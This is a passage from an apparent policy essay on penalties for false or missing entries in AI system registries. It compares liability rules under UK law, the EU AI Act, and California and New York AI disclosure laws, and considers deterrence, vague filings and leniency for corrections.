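A rule that punishes only lies gives managers a reason not to find out what their software does. This is a serious weakness for AI, because the person who fills in the form often won't have built the system. Punishing every error, whatever the excuse, would be unfair where experts disagree about whether a tool is high-risk. The two-level British rule seems the best model, because it makes managers ask the engineers but reserves prison for people who lie.

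### The firm, the officer and the certifier

The firm is the obvious party to fine because it gained from the false or missing entry, but a firm with €50,000 can't pay more than that, whatever the law allows. Its owners can also close it and start another.

The UK therefore also holds individuals responsible. An overseas entity that fails to register commits an offence, and so does every one of its officers. If an entity misses an update and the failure continues, officers who had no part in the original failure also become liable. The verification agent can also commit the offence of false filing.

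The EU AI Act's fines, by contrast, apply to providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain. A provider's entry must name the person responsible for registering the system, who must have legal authority to represent the company, but that person pays nothing unless national law adds a penalty. An outside certifier can also be fined, but hiring software normally doesn't have one.

Personal liability works best when it applies to someone with the power to find out whether the entry is true. If the Lyon provider could have a junior employee sign the entry, the employee would be liable while the managers kept the savings. A director who has to sign has good reason to get a written answer from the engineers first, which an inspector could also use.

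Certifiers need a narrower rule, and the Slovak one, which spares those who took proper care, would suit them.

### What the EU AI Act can punish

The AI Act punishes a missing entry more clearly than a false one. Article 16 requires providers to register high-risk systems, and Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for those that don't.

If the provider instead registers the system but gives false details, Article 99 has a separate fine for incorrect or misleading information, but on a plain reading it doesn't cover a false entry. The fine, of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, applies only to information given to a national authority or a certifier "in reply to a request". A provider files its entry because the law requires it, not because an authority asked.

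An authority could argue that a provider with a false entry hasn't properly registered and should face the larger fine. This reading is sensible, because a duty to register would mean little if a provider could satisfy it with any text. But the Act doesn't state this outright, and a provider facing a €15 million fine would surely contest it.

An authority can get around this problem simply by writing to the provider and asking it to confirm that its entry is correct. If the provider repeats the false statement, it has given misleading information in reply to a request. The smaller fine clearly applies to such a reply, though it may not apply to the entry itself. A few hundred of these letters would be cheap to send.

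False claims of exemption fall under the separate procedure in Article 80. If the system really is exempt but the provider never registered it, Article 99's list of fines doesn't seem to apply, because Article 16 covers only high-risk systems. EU countries have to set their own penalties for breaches that aren't on the list, so the consequences could vary between countries.

The AI Office, which supervises most systems built on their provider's own model, can impose the larger fine for breaches of any provision that applies, including those missing from Article 99's list. A large developer that forgot to register an exempt scheduling tool could face a €15 million fine, while a small firm that made the same mistake might face only the penalty, if any, set by its own country. The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that it fails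 to answer a formal demand for information.

Public bodies may escape fines altogether, because each EU country decides how far its own authorities can be fined. The EU's own institutions, however, can be fined up to €750,000 for most breaches. Most of the known gaps in American registries involve public bodies, so this exception could matter a great deal. Fining a government department only moves public money around, so banning it from using the unregistered system is probably a better sanction.

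Most of this liability does not apply yet. The chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but the €15 million fine for failing to register a hiring tool cannot apply until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

### Penalties in American law

American laws on AI disclosure cover fewer companies and set lower maximum penalties. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, prohibits the largest AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The rule excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which is close to the British idea of a reasonable excuse.

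New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027. It allows penalties, including for false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Both laws target developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Even if the state caught every false statement and collected every penalty, the fine would deter only lies worth less than $1 million to the developer. A developer could easily gain more than that by avoiding a month's delay to a major release. It would probably worry more about damage to its reputation or the cost of a lawsuit than about the fine.

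Neither law would reach a small company that sells software for ranking applicants, but consumer-protection law might. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and doesn't have to prove intent. It could pursue a provider that advertised a ranking tool as a simple filing system, but would have a weaker case over a false registry entry that no customer read. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

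### Vague and silent filers

The main objection to heavy liability is that it could make a registry less informative. A provider that risks millions of euros for a false statement will ask its lawyers to write the entry, and they will prefer wording that nobody can disprove, such as "supports recruiters". Other providers may decide not to register.

Staying off the registry can be rational. Suppose an authority audits 5% of entries, and its audits catch half of the false entries they examine. It finds only 1% of unregistered systems, but the offence is obvious once it finds one. If the fine is €15 million in both cases and the authority collects 80% of it, a false entry costs a provider €300,000 on average and a missing one costs €120,000. If the authority then raised the fine for false entries alone, honest providers would face more risk from innocent mistakes, and dishonest ones would have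 even more reason to stay off the registry.

It is hard to know how large these effects would be, because AI registries have imposed few if any penalties so far. The UK's experience supports the objection only indirectly. Empty entries have increased there, but enforcement against false ones has been so light that fear of liability can hardly be the main reason.

Vagueness is the easier problem to fix. A form can require providers to answer "yes" or "no" to whether their software scores, ranks or filters people. A provider that isn't sure could instead answer "disputed" and give its reasons, and the law could protect it from punishment if those reasons were honest. The authority would then learn about borderline cases without having to look for them.

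To discourage providers from leaving systems unregistered, the expected cost of not registering has to be at least as high as the expected cost of registering falsely. In the example above, the authority could fine missing entries two and a half times as heavily as false ones. Searching harder for unregistered systems would be better, because small providers often could not pay a higher fine.

Leniency for people who correct their entries would help with both problems. Under the AI Act, authorities deciding on a fine have to consider whether the provider itself reported the breach and whether it acted deliberately or carelessly. Companies House reconsiders a case if the entity complies before the warning period ends. In 2018, it got most of the companies it contacted by letter to change their entries without fining anyone.

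But leniency goes too far if a provider can always correct its entry without penalty after the authority writes to it. F is then zero for any provider that answers the letter, and a dishonest one loses nothing by waiting. A registry could instead let providers correct their entries without penalty at any time before it selects them for an audit. After that, it could reduce the fine for a quick and full correction, but should still recover whatever the provider saved while the entry was false.
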